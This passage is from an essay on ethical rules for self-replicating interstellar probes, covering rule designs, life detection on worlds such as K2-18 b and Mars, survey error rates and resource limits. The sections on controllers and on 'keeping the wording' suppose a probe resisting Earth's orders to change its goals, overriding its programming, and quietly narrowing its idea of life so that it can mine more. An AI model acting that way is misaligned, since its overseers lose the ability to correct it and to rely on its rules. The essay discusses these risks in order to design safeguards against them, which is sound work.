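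Watson also assumes that probes travel between neighbouring stars at a tenth of light speed, which takes about 50 years, so he reasonably dismisses the chance that a pre-industrial society will be travelling between planets by the time the probe arrives. But if a probe travelled 4,000 light-years at that speed, its parent's observations would be 4,000 years old at launch and 44,000 years old on arrival.

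### Three forms of the rule

Suppose the designers have agreed on which worlds to protect. They still have to choose how the rule enters into a decision. Let V(a) be the value of an action a to the mission, p the probe's estimate of the probability that a nearby world has life, and D(a) the chance that the action ruins that life if it exists. The rule could take one of these forms:

- **Prohibition:** never do a if it is on the list of forbidden acts and its target is on the list of living worlds.
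- **Penalty:** do whichever a has the highest value of V(a) − λpD(a), where λ is the cost assigned to ruining a living world.
- **Clearance:** do a only if every world it could affect is on the list of worlds shown to be lifeless.

If the rule only prohibits using worlds classified as living, the probe may use a world it has not yet classified, but if the rule requires a world to be cleared as lifeless first, the probe must leave it alone. If the rule instead sets a penalty for using a living world, the decision depends on values such as the size of the penalty and the estimated probability of life.

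Imagine a probe near a planet with an ambiguous atmosphere. It puts the chance of life there at 30 per cent. The planet has a lifeless, metal-rich moon from which the probe could build ten copies, while a poorer asteroid belt farther out would yield eight in the same time. Mining the moon has a 1 per cent chance of ruining any life on the planet, for example if contaminated equipment crashes there. Mining the belt has no such risk. (All these figures are illustrative.)

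A probe forbidden to land on, mine or seed living worlds can still mine the lifeless moon of a living planet. Designers might try to fix this by banning a result instead of a list of acts, so that the probe must never do anything that could harm a living world. But nearly every action, including braking into the system, has some tiny chance of causing harm, so the probe could do almost nothing. To let it act, designers would have to specify a risk small enough to ignore. They would then be deciding how much danger to a living world is acceptable, which an absolute ban was supposed to avoid.

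With a penalty, the answer depends on λ. If each copy is worth 1, the moon scores 10 − 0.003λ and the belt scores 8, so the probe mines the moon whenever λ, the penalty for ruining a living world, is below about 667 copies. With λ at 1,000, the moon scores 7 and the probe goes to the belt. But if it then revises the chance of life from 30 per cent to 15, the moon scores 8.5 and the probe mines it. If the probe also values its more distant descendants, each copy might be worth thousands, and a penalty of 1,000 would have little effect on the choice. Small risks also add up across many probes. If a million probes mined moons like this one and their estimates were accurate, 300,000 of the planets would have life, and the probes would ruin about 3,000 of those while following the rule correctly.

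In *Xenology*, Freitas proposes something close to a penalty rule based on order. He says living beings should act to minimise the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe, and that an ethical act may reduce order locally if it increases the total. He also gives more rights to beings that create more order. A probe that counted as alive could conclude that its factories were worth more than a planet of bacteria. Freitas puts a duty to avoid harm ahead of the duty to create, but he qualifies this with the words "if it is at all possible".

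Under clearance, the probe leaves the moon alone until it can clear the planet too, because mining one could affect the other. That might take centuries or never happen. The probe can still mine the belt, so the rule reduces its copies from ten to eight. If there were no belt, the probe would have to wait or move on.

It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a world is lifeless. In *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker* (2026), Watson argues that doubt about the consequences cannot justify a permanent ban on contact, because such doubt never disappears and would rule out all contact between anyone, ever. Requiring certainty that a world is lifeless would likewise keep probes away from every world. The designers would need a finite standard, perhaps a fixed set of observations over a fixed number of years, and some living worlds would be wrongly judged lifeless. A probe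 would still keep out of any world it had not observed, or where it could not interpret what it observed.

Clearance therefore looks like the best of the three for protecting living worlds, and it restricts the probes little as long as most systems have plenty of lifeless rock. A penalty could still help a probe choose among sites it has already cleared, where a badly chosen weight does less damage. A few outright prohibitions would also be worth keeping in case the clearance procedure fails.

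### Loopholes

Probes can harm a planet without landing on it. A ban on landing would not stop rock from a mine on the planet's moon from falling there. It is also unclear whether taking the moon's metal is itself harmful, and the rules that Freitas collected in *Xenology* include opposite answers. In 1963 Myres McDougal, Harold Lasswell and Ivan Vlasic held that if another race does not use its resources, "we may use them". In 1974 the writer Sylvia Engdahl argued that an intelligent race will someday need its whole solar system, so colonists from elsewhere must leave it alone.

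A computer can't settle that dispute from a definition of "harm", so a physical limit would be easier to apply. For example, the rule could be that nothing the probe launches, moves or breaks loose may come within a million kilometres of a planet it has not cleared. The probe could check this from orbits and masses, without any information about life. The limit would put the metal-rich moon off limits if that moon orbited as close as Earth's Moon does, and it would rule out close passes by Watson's asteroids. Protecting the inhabitants from the shock of seeing the probe would need a separate limit on its visibility.

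Suppose the probe detects a natural asteroid heading for a living planet and could deflect it. If harm includes failing to help, the protection rule requires the probe to intervene. Freitas accepts such a duty. His three canons are, in order, to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create, and he calls a failure to preserve unethical. Watson argues that if a probe could have prevented a disaster with little effort and did nothing, the planet's inhabitants would conclude that the probe's makers cared more about something else, and they might reasonably regard the probe as hostile.

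His argument is persuasive where there are inhabitants who can draw such conclusions. But a duty to prevent harm has no obvious limit. Over billions of years, a living planet will go through impacts and ice ages, and its star will eventually grow too bright. A probe that had to prevent all this would need permanent machinery near the planet, including equipment to steer asteroids, and a fault in that machinery could cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. A rule that covers only the probe's actions seems safer for a machine that nobody can supervise, although it means the probe will sometimes let a biosphere die when it could have saved it.

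A rule that binds "the probe" may also fail to bind what the probe makes. Watson's probe builds sub-probes, energy farms and relays at its destination, and an instruction that the probe must not land would still let the sub-probes land. The designers could close this gap by treating anything the probe's machines do as done by the probe. They could also forbid the probe to build any machine that navigates by itself unless that machine carries the whole rule, including this clause. The clause can include itself without endless repetition because von Neumann's copier can duplicate it like any other text. A machine too simple to hold the rule, such as a digger, would have to work under the probe's direct control.

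Full descendants are harder to control, because the parent cannot watch them after they leave and can only decide whether to send them. Watson lets the parent postpone a launch indefinitely if its observations of the target are discouraging, so in effect he applies the constraints to launching itself. Otherwise, a probe could be allowed to behave well in its own system while sending copies to places where they were likely to do harm.

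Finally, a rule that protects "worlds with life" no longer protects a world whose life has gone. If a lander accidentally sterilised a planet, the next survey would find no life, and the rule would allow a factory there. A probe might also contaminate a planet and then disregard the native microbes, mistaking them for ones it had brought. Fasan's list has a similar gap. Whoever does damage must repair it, but nobody may demand the impossible, so a race that destroys another world beyond repair owes nothing, although it would owe repairs if it had done less damage.

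To prevent this, designers could let a probe approve a world for use only on the basis of observations made before any of its equipment could have arrived there. Later observations could rule out a world but not approve one. The disadvantage is that some false alarms would permanently rule out lifeless worlds.

### Fixed and learning controllers

A computer must apply each of these rules, and it is hard to know how much that computer should be able to learn. Ellery and Eiben considered this question for a self-replicating machine on the Moon in their 2019 paper *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*. As one of several safeguards against runaway replication, they would stop the machine from learning once it is at work. Its controller would be an analogue neural network, a circuit of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Engineers would train the weights beforehand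 and then fix them, so that the machine's behaviour stays known and under control. Ellery and Eiben report a two-neuron circuit of this type that steers a small desktop robot around obstacles, which is a much easier task than recognising a biosphere.

They admit that printed circuits vary slightly, so the weights need fine adjustment after manufacture, which a ban on learning forbids. Their paper also describes EvoSphere, a scheme for evolving robots in which each new robot adjusts its behaviour to its body in a "nursery" before it goes to work. A probe's factory could do something similar, tuning each controller against stored test signals and then locking the weights. No engineer would be there to check the result, so the quality of the tests would matter a great deal.

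Fixed weights guarantee that the same input will produce the same output a thousand years later, provided that the circuit keeps no memory of earlier inputs. But the designers know what that output will be only for inputs like the ones they tried. They can't say how the network will respond to a planet with a chemistry that nobody imagined.

The danger depends on the form of the rule. Under a prohibition, a controller that fails to recognise strange life treats the planet as open. Under clearance, the same failure can leave the planet closed, as long as the network can classify the planet as "unfamiliar". A network trained only to sort planets into living and lifeless lacks that category, and may classify an unfamiliar living planet as lifeless with high confidence. A fixed controller therefore suits clearance much better than a prohibition, but only if the designers include the third category.

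Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a very different controller, a "Philosopher" probe that creates its exploration strategy on arrival, using what it learned during the approach, and can build sub-probes from local material. Such a machine might detect that a coloured crust on a rock grows back after a storm, and investigate, where a fixed program would record a mineral. Watson also relies on the probe's judgement, leaving it to decide, after long study, whether contact would do harm. But designers cannot predict what a machine will conclude from things they have never seen. On a long voyage, a probe might connect its data in new ways and override its programming, a danger Michaud compares to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

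Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, wants "an ethical AI", one capable enough to run the probe but constrained from doing harm. He thinks large language models are an unlikely basis for very advanced AI because they do not interact with the physical world through sensors and motors. For starships he prefers hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. This gives designers a goal, but it leaves open whether a single machine can be clever enough to understand an alien planet and still be predictable.

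Ellery and Eiben considered a compromise in which designers shape the learning by building in some knowledge first. They were sceptical, arguing that "partial control is no control" and is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. That seems too sweeping. Control over one part of a machine is useful if the other part can't get around it. For example, a learning system could study planets and rule out mining on any that looked suspicious, while only a fixed circuit with its own instruments could approve mining. Most of the learner's mistakes would then make the probe lose mining sites. Ellery and Eiben's warning would still apply if the learner could decide where those instruments pointed, or build a copy of the probe without the circuit. Their objection is therefore a good reason to keep the two parts separate, though that may be very difficult in a machine that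 builds its own successors.

### Keeping the wording and losing the meaning

A capable probe might have its own reasons to preserve the rule. Suppose it chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results against its present goals, one of which is that living worlds stay untouched. If it considered deleting that goal, it would predict that it and its descendants would then mine such worlds. That outcome scores badly against its present goals, so it would keep the goal and try to ensure that its copies had it too. For the same reason, it would resist an order from Earth to change the goal, even if the change were an improvement.

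This works only if the rule is among the probe's goals. If the probe's one goal is to make copies, and the rule is a separate check that blocks some of its choices, the same reasoning favors removing the rule, because the probe could make more copies without it. A penalty is always part of the goal, but designers could add a prohibition or a clearance requirement either as a goal or as a separate check. A simple fixed circuit like Ellery and Eiben's does not reason about its future, so it has no motive to keep or remove the rule, which lasts as long as the hardware works and is copied accurately.

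Even a probe with a perfect copy of the rule could come to apply it differently. The word "life" has no effect until some part of the machine sorts planets into living and lifeless. Researchers call connecting symbols to things in the world "symbol grounding", and Ellery's hybrid machines would depend on it. In a probe that learns, this connection can change even if the wording of the rule doesn't.

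Suppose fifty generations of probes study planets with slow chemical cycles in their rocks, and every one turns out to be lifeless. The probes learn to ignore such cycles. The next planet has organisms that live in the rock and take a century to divide. The probe classifies the planet as lifeless and mines it, which is consistent with the rule as the probe has learned to apply it.

This kind of change is more likely to narrow a probe's idea of life than to widen it, because a narrower idea leaves more worlds open to use. In the example of the metal-rich moon, the probe had only to halve its estimate of the chance of life for the better mine to become available. If a learning system does better by its own measure when it makes more copies, it will tend to move toward the narrower idea, without anything that a person would call dishonesty. The meanings of other words could shift too. Watson's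 constraints forbid changes that would "significantly" affect the inhabitants, and a lineage of probes could change what it counts as significant.

The designers could freeze their own definition of life, but that would also freeze its mistakes. If probes discovered life that was not based on carbon, the definition ought to change, and a probe has no independent way to check whether a change corrects the definition or distorts it. As a partial safeguard, the designers could store a library of example planets with their own answers, and require each new probe to reproduce those answers before it acts. That would catch some changes in meaning, but only for kinds of planet the designers had imagined.

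Another option is to let later probes widen the definition of life but never narrow it. Over thousands of generations the definition might become so broad that the probes found nothing they were allowed to mine, and the lineage would die out. That would end the exploration, but living worlds would be safe from the probes.

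## How a probe would tell that a world is inhabited

A probe that must establish that a world is lifeless before using it needs a way to recognise life, but nobody has confirmed life anywhere except on Earth. Elsewhere, astronomers have found only possible biosignatures, which are observations that may indicate life, such as a gas that is hard to explain without it. A probe could look for these in four stages. Its parent would take spectra of the planet before launch, and the probe would then observe the planet on approach, map it from orbit and sample its surface. Astronomers have tried versions of all four stages in or from the Solar System, and three of the results are still disputed.

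### Spectra taken from another star

When a planet passes in front of its star, a little starlight shines through the planet's atmosphere. Each gas there absorbs particular wavelengths, so an observer can identify the gases by which wavelengths are missing. This only works if the observer sees the orbit edge-on, as about one in 200 distant observers would for a planet like Earth around a star like the Sun. Otherwise, the parent probe would need a telescope that blocks the star's glare and collects light from the planet itself, which nobody has yet managed for a planet the size of Earth.

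Either way, the parent probe can only detect life that has changed a whole atmosphere. Earth has had life for about 3.5 billion years but much oxygen in its air for only about 2.4 billion, so a survey that relied on oxygen would have missed life on Earth for about a billion years. Life in an ocean sealed under ice might never be detected. A survey could also mistake a lifeless world for a living one, for example because of the oxygen that Gros expects on hot young planets whose water has broken up.

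K2-18 b, a planet 124 light-years away, shows how hard it is to tell whether a world is inhabited, even with many astronomers checking the evidence. It is about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and orbits a red dwarf at a distance where liquid water might exist. Astronomers first thought that the Hubble Space Telescope had detected water vapour there, but in 2023 observations with the James Webb Space Telescope showed that the signal came from methane. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) then reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) or a related sulphur gas. On Earth, nearly all DMS comes from marine life. The result was about three sigma, which here means that the data were about 20 times as probable under a model atmosphere with the gas as under one without it.

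That ratio depends on what the rival model contains. Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025) allowed for other gases in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, and the detection vanished. They tried over 90 alternatives, and propyne, a simple hydrocarbon, fitted better than DMS, according to Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated*. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) combined all of the planet's JWST spectra and also found too little evidence for either sulphur gas.

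*K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there was any signal to explain. In the unprocessed spectrum, neighbouring wavelength channels differed by 663 parts per million on average, while the features in the published spectrum measured only about 250. Astronomers group channels together to reduce this scatter. With the grouping the team considered most reliable, 87.5 per cent of its model fits did not favour DMS or its relative.

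Even a certain detection of dimethyl sulfide (DMS) would not show whether life produced it. Researchers have found DMS in a comet and in interstellar space, and *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025) showed with chemical models that it can form without life in a deep atmosphere, starting when light and heat break apart hydrogen sulfide.

The latest work makes an instrument fault less likely but does not identify the gas. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, searched ten planets for more than 150 gases. A fault should leave similar patterns in all ten spectra, but only K2-18 b and two other temperate planets of its type showed hints of complex molecules. Three of the four authors also made the original claim, though, and the survey left out Stevenson's versions of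 K2-18 b's spectrum. DMS passed the survey's threshold in all five versions it included, and so did diethyl sulfide and chloroethane. The search also picked out sulfuryl chloride on WASP-17 b, a gas giant at about 1,500 °C. Nobody has ever found that chemical in nature, and silicate clouds are a likelier explanation.

A broader search by Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025), *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules in the Atmosphere of Exoplanet K2-18*, also considered whether each gas had a plausible source. Binet and colleagues interpret it as favouring DMS. Researchers also disagree about the planet itself. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) defends the idea that it has an ocean beneath a hydrogen atmosphere. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) finds no strong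 evidence for a water-rich interior and no need to invoke DMS. As of September 2026, astronomers had not scheduled another mid-infrared observation of K2-18 b in transit.

Designers would probably train a probe on the first biosignatures that astronomers confirm, and those may not be typical. *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (2026) compares K2-18 b to 51 Pegasi b, the first planet found around a Sun-like star. 51 Pegasi b is a giant in a very tight orbit, which made it easy to detect but is unusual among planets.

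### The approach and the view from orbit

The new probe can improve on its parent's spectra because it is so much closer. The smallest detail that a telescope can resolve is about

x = 1.22 λd/D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, d is the distance and D is the diameter of the mirror. With visible light and a one-metre mirror, that is about 900 km from ten times the Earth–Sun distance, which is enough to tell continents from oceans. The probe no longer needs the planet to cross its star, and it can wait in the outer system for years to see whether gases rise and fall with the seasons.

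This stage has had one fair test, in December 1990, when the Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter and Carl Sagan and colleagues used its instruments to look for life. They found plentiful oxygen together with methane, which oxygen ought to destroy, and a surface pigment that absorbed red light. Radio transmissions were the clearest sign of intelligence, since photographs of small parts of the surface showed no sure trace of a civilisation. But Earth is about as easy a case as a probe could meet, and the researchers already knew it was inhabited.

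From an orbit 500 km up, the same one-metre mirror resolves details about 30 cm across. Orbiters can also map minerals and warm spots, and find places where gas leaks from the ground. But the limit suggested earlier would keep probes at least a million kilometres away, where the smallest detail the mirror could resolve is about 600 metres across. A ten-metre mirror would reduce that to 60 metres. Designers could relax the limit for orbiters, but a low orbiter that breaks down may eventually fall onto the planet.

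Spacecraft have studied Mars from orbit for more than 50 years without settling whether it has life. Sparse microbes, or microbes a few metres down in rock, may change nothing that an orbiter can measure. Life in an ocean under ice is nearly as hard to detect. An orbiter can detect the ocean from its effect on a moon's gravity or magnetic field, but this shows only that life would have somewhere to live. Saturn's moon Enceladus is an exception because it sprays water from its ocean into space. The Cassini spacecraft flew through the spray and detected salts and organic molecules.

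A probe could search for life with an unfamiliar chemistry by looking for anything that lifeless processes fail to explain. It would not have to assume what the life was made of, but it would need to know nearly everything that lifeless chemistry can do. For example, researchers had proposed dimethyl sulfide (DMS) as a sign of life on the planet K2-18 b before others worked out how the gas could form without life. A probe with an incomplete list of such processes would give false alarms, but these are less dangerous than missing life whose products look like those of lifeless chemistry.

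### Samples from the ground

In 1976 two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for microbes. In one experiment, each lander added a weak nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon, because microbes that ate it were expected to give off radioactive gas. Gas appeared quickly, but almost none appeared when the lander heated the soil to 160 °C before adding the solution, which should kill microbes. The scientists had agreed in advance that this combination of results would count as evidence of life.

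Two other findings changed most people's minds. Further doses of nutrient did not produce another burst of gas, though they should have if microbes were growing. A separate instrument heated soil and found no organic molecules that the scientists could attribute to Mars, so the soil seemed to lack the material microbes are made of. Most researchers concluded that a reactive chemical in the soil had broken down the nutrients. But in 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorate in Martian soil. Perchlorate destroys organic matter when heated, so the Viking instrument may have destroyed any organic molecules in its samples. Most researchers still think Viking did not find life, though the experiment's designers, Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, were arguing that it did as late as 2016. Stevenson and colleagues list Viking among the claims of life that the scientific community challenged and that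 were never confirmed.

A probe running a fixed program based on the science of 1976 would have reported life on Mars if the program relied on the nutrient test alone, but would have judged the planet lifeless if the program also required organic molecules. Another mission showed 32 years later why neither conclusion was reliable.

A more recent case is Cheyava Falls, a rock that the Perseverance rover found in Jezero Crater, in mudstone from an ancient river valley. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 mm across and pale spots up to a millimetre wide with dark rims. The specks and rims are probably vivianite, an iron phosphate, and the pale centres probably contain greigite, an iron sulphide. On Earth, both minerals can form when microbes use iron and sulphate to consume organic matter.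 The mudstone contains organic carbon, and the rover found the most of these minerals and the least rust where it detected the most carbon. No orbiter could have seen any of this, because the spots are hundreds of times too small.

The team first tried to explain the rock without life. Some organic compounds can convert iron in this way at 10 to 80 °C, so the phosphate is fairly easy to explain. The sulfide is harder to explain because, without microbes, organic matter converts sulfate extremely slowly below 150 to 200 °C. The rock shows no clear signs of such heat, which would have required burial about 5 km deep. Volcanic gas could have brought sulfide from elsewhere, but the rover had found no trace of a source. The team calls the find a "potential biosignature", meaning that life could explain it but researchers need more data before deciding. The claim has no sigma value because nobody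 knows how often lifeless chemistry would produce such a pattern.

A follow-up study using more data from the rover found that the carbon consists of large, complex molecules, which resemble carbon from living and lifeless sources on Earth and from meteorites. Kyle Uckert, who co-led the study, says in Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) that this does not strengthen the case for either a living or a lifeless origin. Only samples brought to Earth can settle the question, according to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*. Even then, laboratory tests might not give a simple answer. The rover drilled a sample in July 2024 and still has it. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that estimates for bringing the rover's samples to Earth reached 11 billion dollars, with a return around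 2040, and that NASA's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended the programme.

### Error rates over a hundred billion worlds

Suppose that 1 per cent of worlds are inhabited, and that a survey detects life on 90 per cent of those and gives false alarms on 5 per cent of sterile worlds. Out of 10,000 worlds, 100 have life, and the survey flags 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sterile worlds. About 85 per cent of the 585 flagged worlds are therefore sterile.

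This record would be terrible for announcing the discovery of life, but it is tolerable for a protection rule because the false alarms close only one sterile world in 20. The 10 missed worlds matter more. Only about one cleared world in 940 has life, but a lineage that tests 100 billion worlds will wrongly clear 100 million inhabited ones.

Adding a second test with the same error rates can make the probe miss life less often or more often, depending on how it combines the results. Suppose each test misses life on 10 per cent of inhabited worlds, and the two tests err independently. If the probe leaves a world alone when either test indicates life, it will miss life only when both tests do, which happens on 1 per cent of inhabited worlds. If it leaves a world alone only when both tests indicate life, it will miss life on 19 per cent.

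| Procedure, for 100 billion worlds | Inhabited worlds wrongly cleared | Sterile worlds wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 100 million | 4.95 billion |
| Two independent tests, either alarm closes | 10 million | 9.65 billion |
| Two independent tests, both alarms needed | 190 million | 0.25 billion |
| Two tests with a shared blind spot, either alarm closes | about 80 million | 9.65 billion |

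Scientists usually want several lines of evidence to agree before they accept a claim of life. Stevenson and colleagues apply five questions that researchers drew up for this purpose: whether the signal is real, whether scientists have identified it correctly, whether something lifeless could produce it, whether life would be likely to produce it in that environment, and whether independent evidence agrees. These questions are good safeguards against announcing life too early. But if a probe treated every world that failed them as lifeless, they would work like the third row of the table. K2-18 b does not pass, but that doesn't show it is sterile. To clear a world as lifeless, the probe needs a separate set of questions, such as whether its instruments would have detected life if it were there.

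The last row of the table assumes that, of every 10 inhabited worlds a single test misses, 8 have life that neither test can detect, perhaps because it lives under ice. The second test finds most of the other 2, but none of the 8. A third or fourth test that also can't detect such life would hardly reduce the number of missed worlds below 80 million. Two atmospheric spectra taken with different telescopes would probably miss the same worlds, whereas a spectrum and a drill core fail for different reasons. The missed worlds would mostly be of kinds the designers had failed to think of, so the lineage might mine every world with one form of life while sparing nearly all those with another.

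Nobody could measure a detection rate, such as 90 per cent, for a real survey, because researchers would have to try the survey on many inhabited worlds and they know of only one. They could measure the rate of false alarms better, by testing the survey on worlds that are surely sterile. Binet and colleagues did something like this when they included seven planets too hot or too large for life. Designers should therefore treat any claimed detection rate as a guess, and prefer procedures that still protect most living worlds if the guess is far too high.

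### Looking without contaminating

Of the four stages, only sampling could find sparse microbes underground, but it is also the most likely to harm them. A lander can cause forward contamination, the transfer of life or other active material from one world to another by spacecraft. NASA baked the Viking landers at over 110 °C to kill Earth microbes, and existing planetary protection categories set stricter standards for landers than for orbiters. Probes built on airless moons might never have been near a microbe, which would make contamination less likely unless an ancestor had sampled a living world and passed something on. A lander that can copy itself is also active material, so designers should give samplers no ability to build anything.

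Finding no life in one sample doesn't show that a planet is lifeless, because there may be life elsewhere. If a probe tests n randomly chosen sites and finds none, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence that life occupies less than about 3/n of the sites, provided that the test always detects life where it is present. Showing that life occupies less than 1 per cent of the surface therefore takes about 300 landings. If each landing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the planet (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one of the 300 does so is 26 per cent. More landings give stronger evidence that the planet is sterile, but also increase the risk of harming any life the probe has missed.

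Designers could avoid the need to detect life by permanently barring probes from every world where life seems possible. A probe would only have to check for conditions such as liquid water and a source of energy, which is much easier than detecting organisms. This rule would protect hidden oceans and thinly inhabited deserts, along with many sterile worlds that happened to be warm and wet. It would not protect life in conditions that the designers thought could not support it.

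Observing from a distance can sometimes give a probe reason to leave alone a world that had seemed unable to support life, but it cannot rule out life under the surface. A probe could learn more without landing on the world itself by collecting material thrown off it, either from a spray like the one on Enceladus or from rocks that impacts have blasted onto a nearby moon. This evidence may still be ambiguous. In 1996 researchers reported possible fossil microbes in ALH 84001, a meteorite from Mars, but most scientists were not convinced.

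Sterile sampling could give the best answer, but the Martian rock Cheyava Falls suggests that a rover alone would often fail to give one. The probe would need a full laboratory, which it could build on a lifeless moon. That would bring possibly living material to the probe's own factory, so the probe would have to abandon the laboratory permanently and build its offspring elsewhere.

Sampling a habitable planet to decide whether to use it seems not worth the large risk, because the planet offers little that the probe could not mine elsewhere. Sampling makes more sense on a body the probe plans to mine. Freitas's factory needs a moon about 100 km across, which is probably too small to keep an ocean warm, and mining it would do far more damage than drilling a few cores. The probe could drill those cores with sterile equipment before it starts mining, and move elsewhere if it found anything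 like the spots in the Martian rock Cheyava Falls. Organic molecules alone would be weak evidence of life, because they are common in meteorites.

### How long a clearance should last

Life could still start on a world that is lifeless today. Life appeared on Earth within about a billion years of the planet's formation, so we can assume, very roughly, that a lifeless world that could support life has a one in a billion chance of developing it each year. Over the thousand years that one of Freitas's factories operates, the chance is one in a million. Over a million years it is one in 1,000, about the same as the one in 940 chance that a single test in the earlier example had missed existing life. After that, life is more likely to have started since the test than to have been missed by it.

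On these figures, a clearance based on one test should expire after about a million years. Two independent tests reduce the error to about one in 9,000, so new life becomes the larger risk after only about 110,000 years. The real rate at which life starts could be many times higher or lower. Earth is a poor guide to that rate, since nobody would be here to study the question if life had not started.

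A dry asteroid with no source of liquid water could stay cleared much longer than a warm planet, but its clearance should lapse if conditions change, for instance if a brightening star begins to melt buried ice. If only observations made before a probe's equipment arrives can approve a world, a mining site's clearance can never be renewed once it expires. A factory would then have to finish its work within the original period, which Freitas's design could easily do, and later probes could not reopen the mine.

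## How much material a probe may take

A probe that finds a lifeless moon still needs a limit on how much of it to dig up. Nobody seems to have written such a limit for self-replicating probes. The evidence is a mass budget for one design, some lists of useful materials, and a proposal to ration human industry in the Solar System. Most of the comparisons below are arithmetic on those figures.

### The needs of one probe

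Without its fuel, Freitas's probe has a mass of 560,000 tonnes. A nickel-iron asteroid of that mass would be about 50 metres across, roughly the size of the one that made Meteor Crater in Arizona. The fuel adds 10.1 million tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium, light isotopes that the probe collects from a giant planet. (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the dry mass as 107,000 tonnes, but in the original paper that is the mass of the upper part of the craft, including its fuel.)

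The table compares these needs with the mass of the main asteroid belt, about 2.4 × 10^21 kg, and with Ellery's estimate of the helium-3 in the upper tenth of Jupiter's atmosphere. For rhodium, a rare metal in the probe's heat shielding, the comparison assumes the same concentration in the belt as in primitive meteorites, about 0.13 parts per million.

| Need | Per probe | Supply | Probes it would cover |
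|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except fuel | 560,000 tonnes | 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes (belt) | 4.3 trillion |
| Ore to dig through | 60 billion tonnes | 2.4 × 10^18 tonnes (belt) | 40 million |
| Helium-3 | 6.1 million tonnes | 7 × 10^17 tonnes (Jupiter) | 115 billion |
| Rhodium | 595 tonnes | 3 × 10^11 tonnes (belt) | 500 million |

The first two rows differ so much because the diggers dig up about 100,000 tonnes of rock for every tonne of finished probe. Nearly all of that rock stays behind in heaps, so a limit on what the probe carries away would hardly restrict the digging.

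The source of the fuel matters even more. Collecting a probe's helium-3 from Jupiter would remove about one part in 100 billion of the planet's accessible supply. As an alternative to a giant planet, Freitas suggests taking apart a comet 50 to 100 km across, with a mass of 10^17 to 10^18 kg. That might yield enough helium-3 for at least one probe, so making each copy could destroy an entire comet.

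A few copies therefore take almost nothing from a system like ours if they use a giant planet for fuel and then stop. Industry that keeps growing could take far more. Freitas's factory stops growing at 346,000 tonnes, but if it kept doubling every 52 years, it would outweigh the asteroid belt after about 2,700 years. Ellery imagines smaller factories that each build two more every six months, reaching 1.5 million across parts of the Moon in 6.5 years. At that rate, 20-tonne factories would in theory use up the belt in 18 years, though a shortage of power or accessible rock would surely slow them long before that.

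Ellery also suggests other jobs for his probe, such as building O'Neill colonies, rotating space habitats for hundreds of thousands of people. Building one colony would take the 1.5 million factories 160 years at a combined 90 million tonnes a year. The total, about 14 billion tonnes, is the mass of 26,000 of Freitas's probes without their fuel. Forbidding the probe to build anything except copies of itself and its instruments would save far more material than making each copy lighter.

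### Elements that run short

A system can have plenty of rock and still be short of particular elements. Freitas's inventory covers 84 elements, including about 120 tonnes of gold. Ellery instead asks how few materials a replicator could get by with. His list is mostly iron, aluminium, nickel, cobalt, glass, ceramics and silicone plastics, with tungsten for vacuum tubes and selenium for light sensors. In the abundances he uses, there is one nickel atom for about every 90 iron atoms, and one cobalt atom for every 1,700. Tungsten and selenium are much rarer still. He expects metallic asteroids to supply the tungsten, nickel and cobalt.

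Which materials are scarce depends on where the probe digs. Ellery puts carbon at about 100 parts per million on the Moon, while some asteroids are rich in it. The rare-earth metal neodymium reaches 180 parts per million in some lunar deposits but less than 8 in carbon-rich asteroids. Designers can also avoid some materials altogether. For a fission reactor built on the Moon, Ellery leaves out beryllium and thinks he could do without molybdenum and manganese, though a more efficient reactor would need zirconium, which is hard to obtain there. The reactor's fuel, thorium, is plentiful. His 1.5 million factories would burn almost 4,000 tonnes a year, and the lunar crust holds about 10^13 tonnes.

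He wants probes to use common rock-forming minerals and leave exotic and scarce materials alone, so that they do not deprive any inhabitants of critical resources. This is sensible and would require little change to his design, which already avoids most rare elements, although the starship still burns helium-3. The limit should apply to each element separately, because a probe could stay within a generous limit on total mass and still take all the easily accessible tungsten.

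### Leaving seven eighths unused

The best-known proposal for rationing a planetary system concerns human industry. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Elvis and the philosopher Milligan argue that humanity should use no more than one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. The rest would be wilderness in the loose sense that people could visit and study it but not treat it as a resource.

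Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because an exponentially growing economy that has used an eighth of its resources will have used a quarter after one more doubling, half after two and everything after three. People are bad at noticing this in time. As an example, they cite the two dozen rabbits released in Australia in 1859, which became 22 million within six years. That took about 20 doublings, and three doublings before the end there were only an eighth as many.

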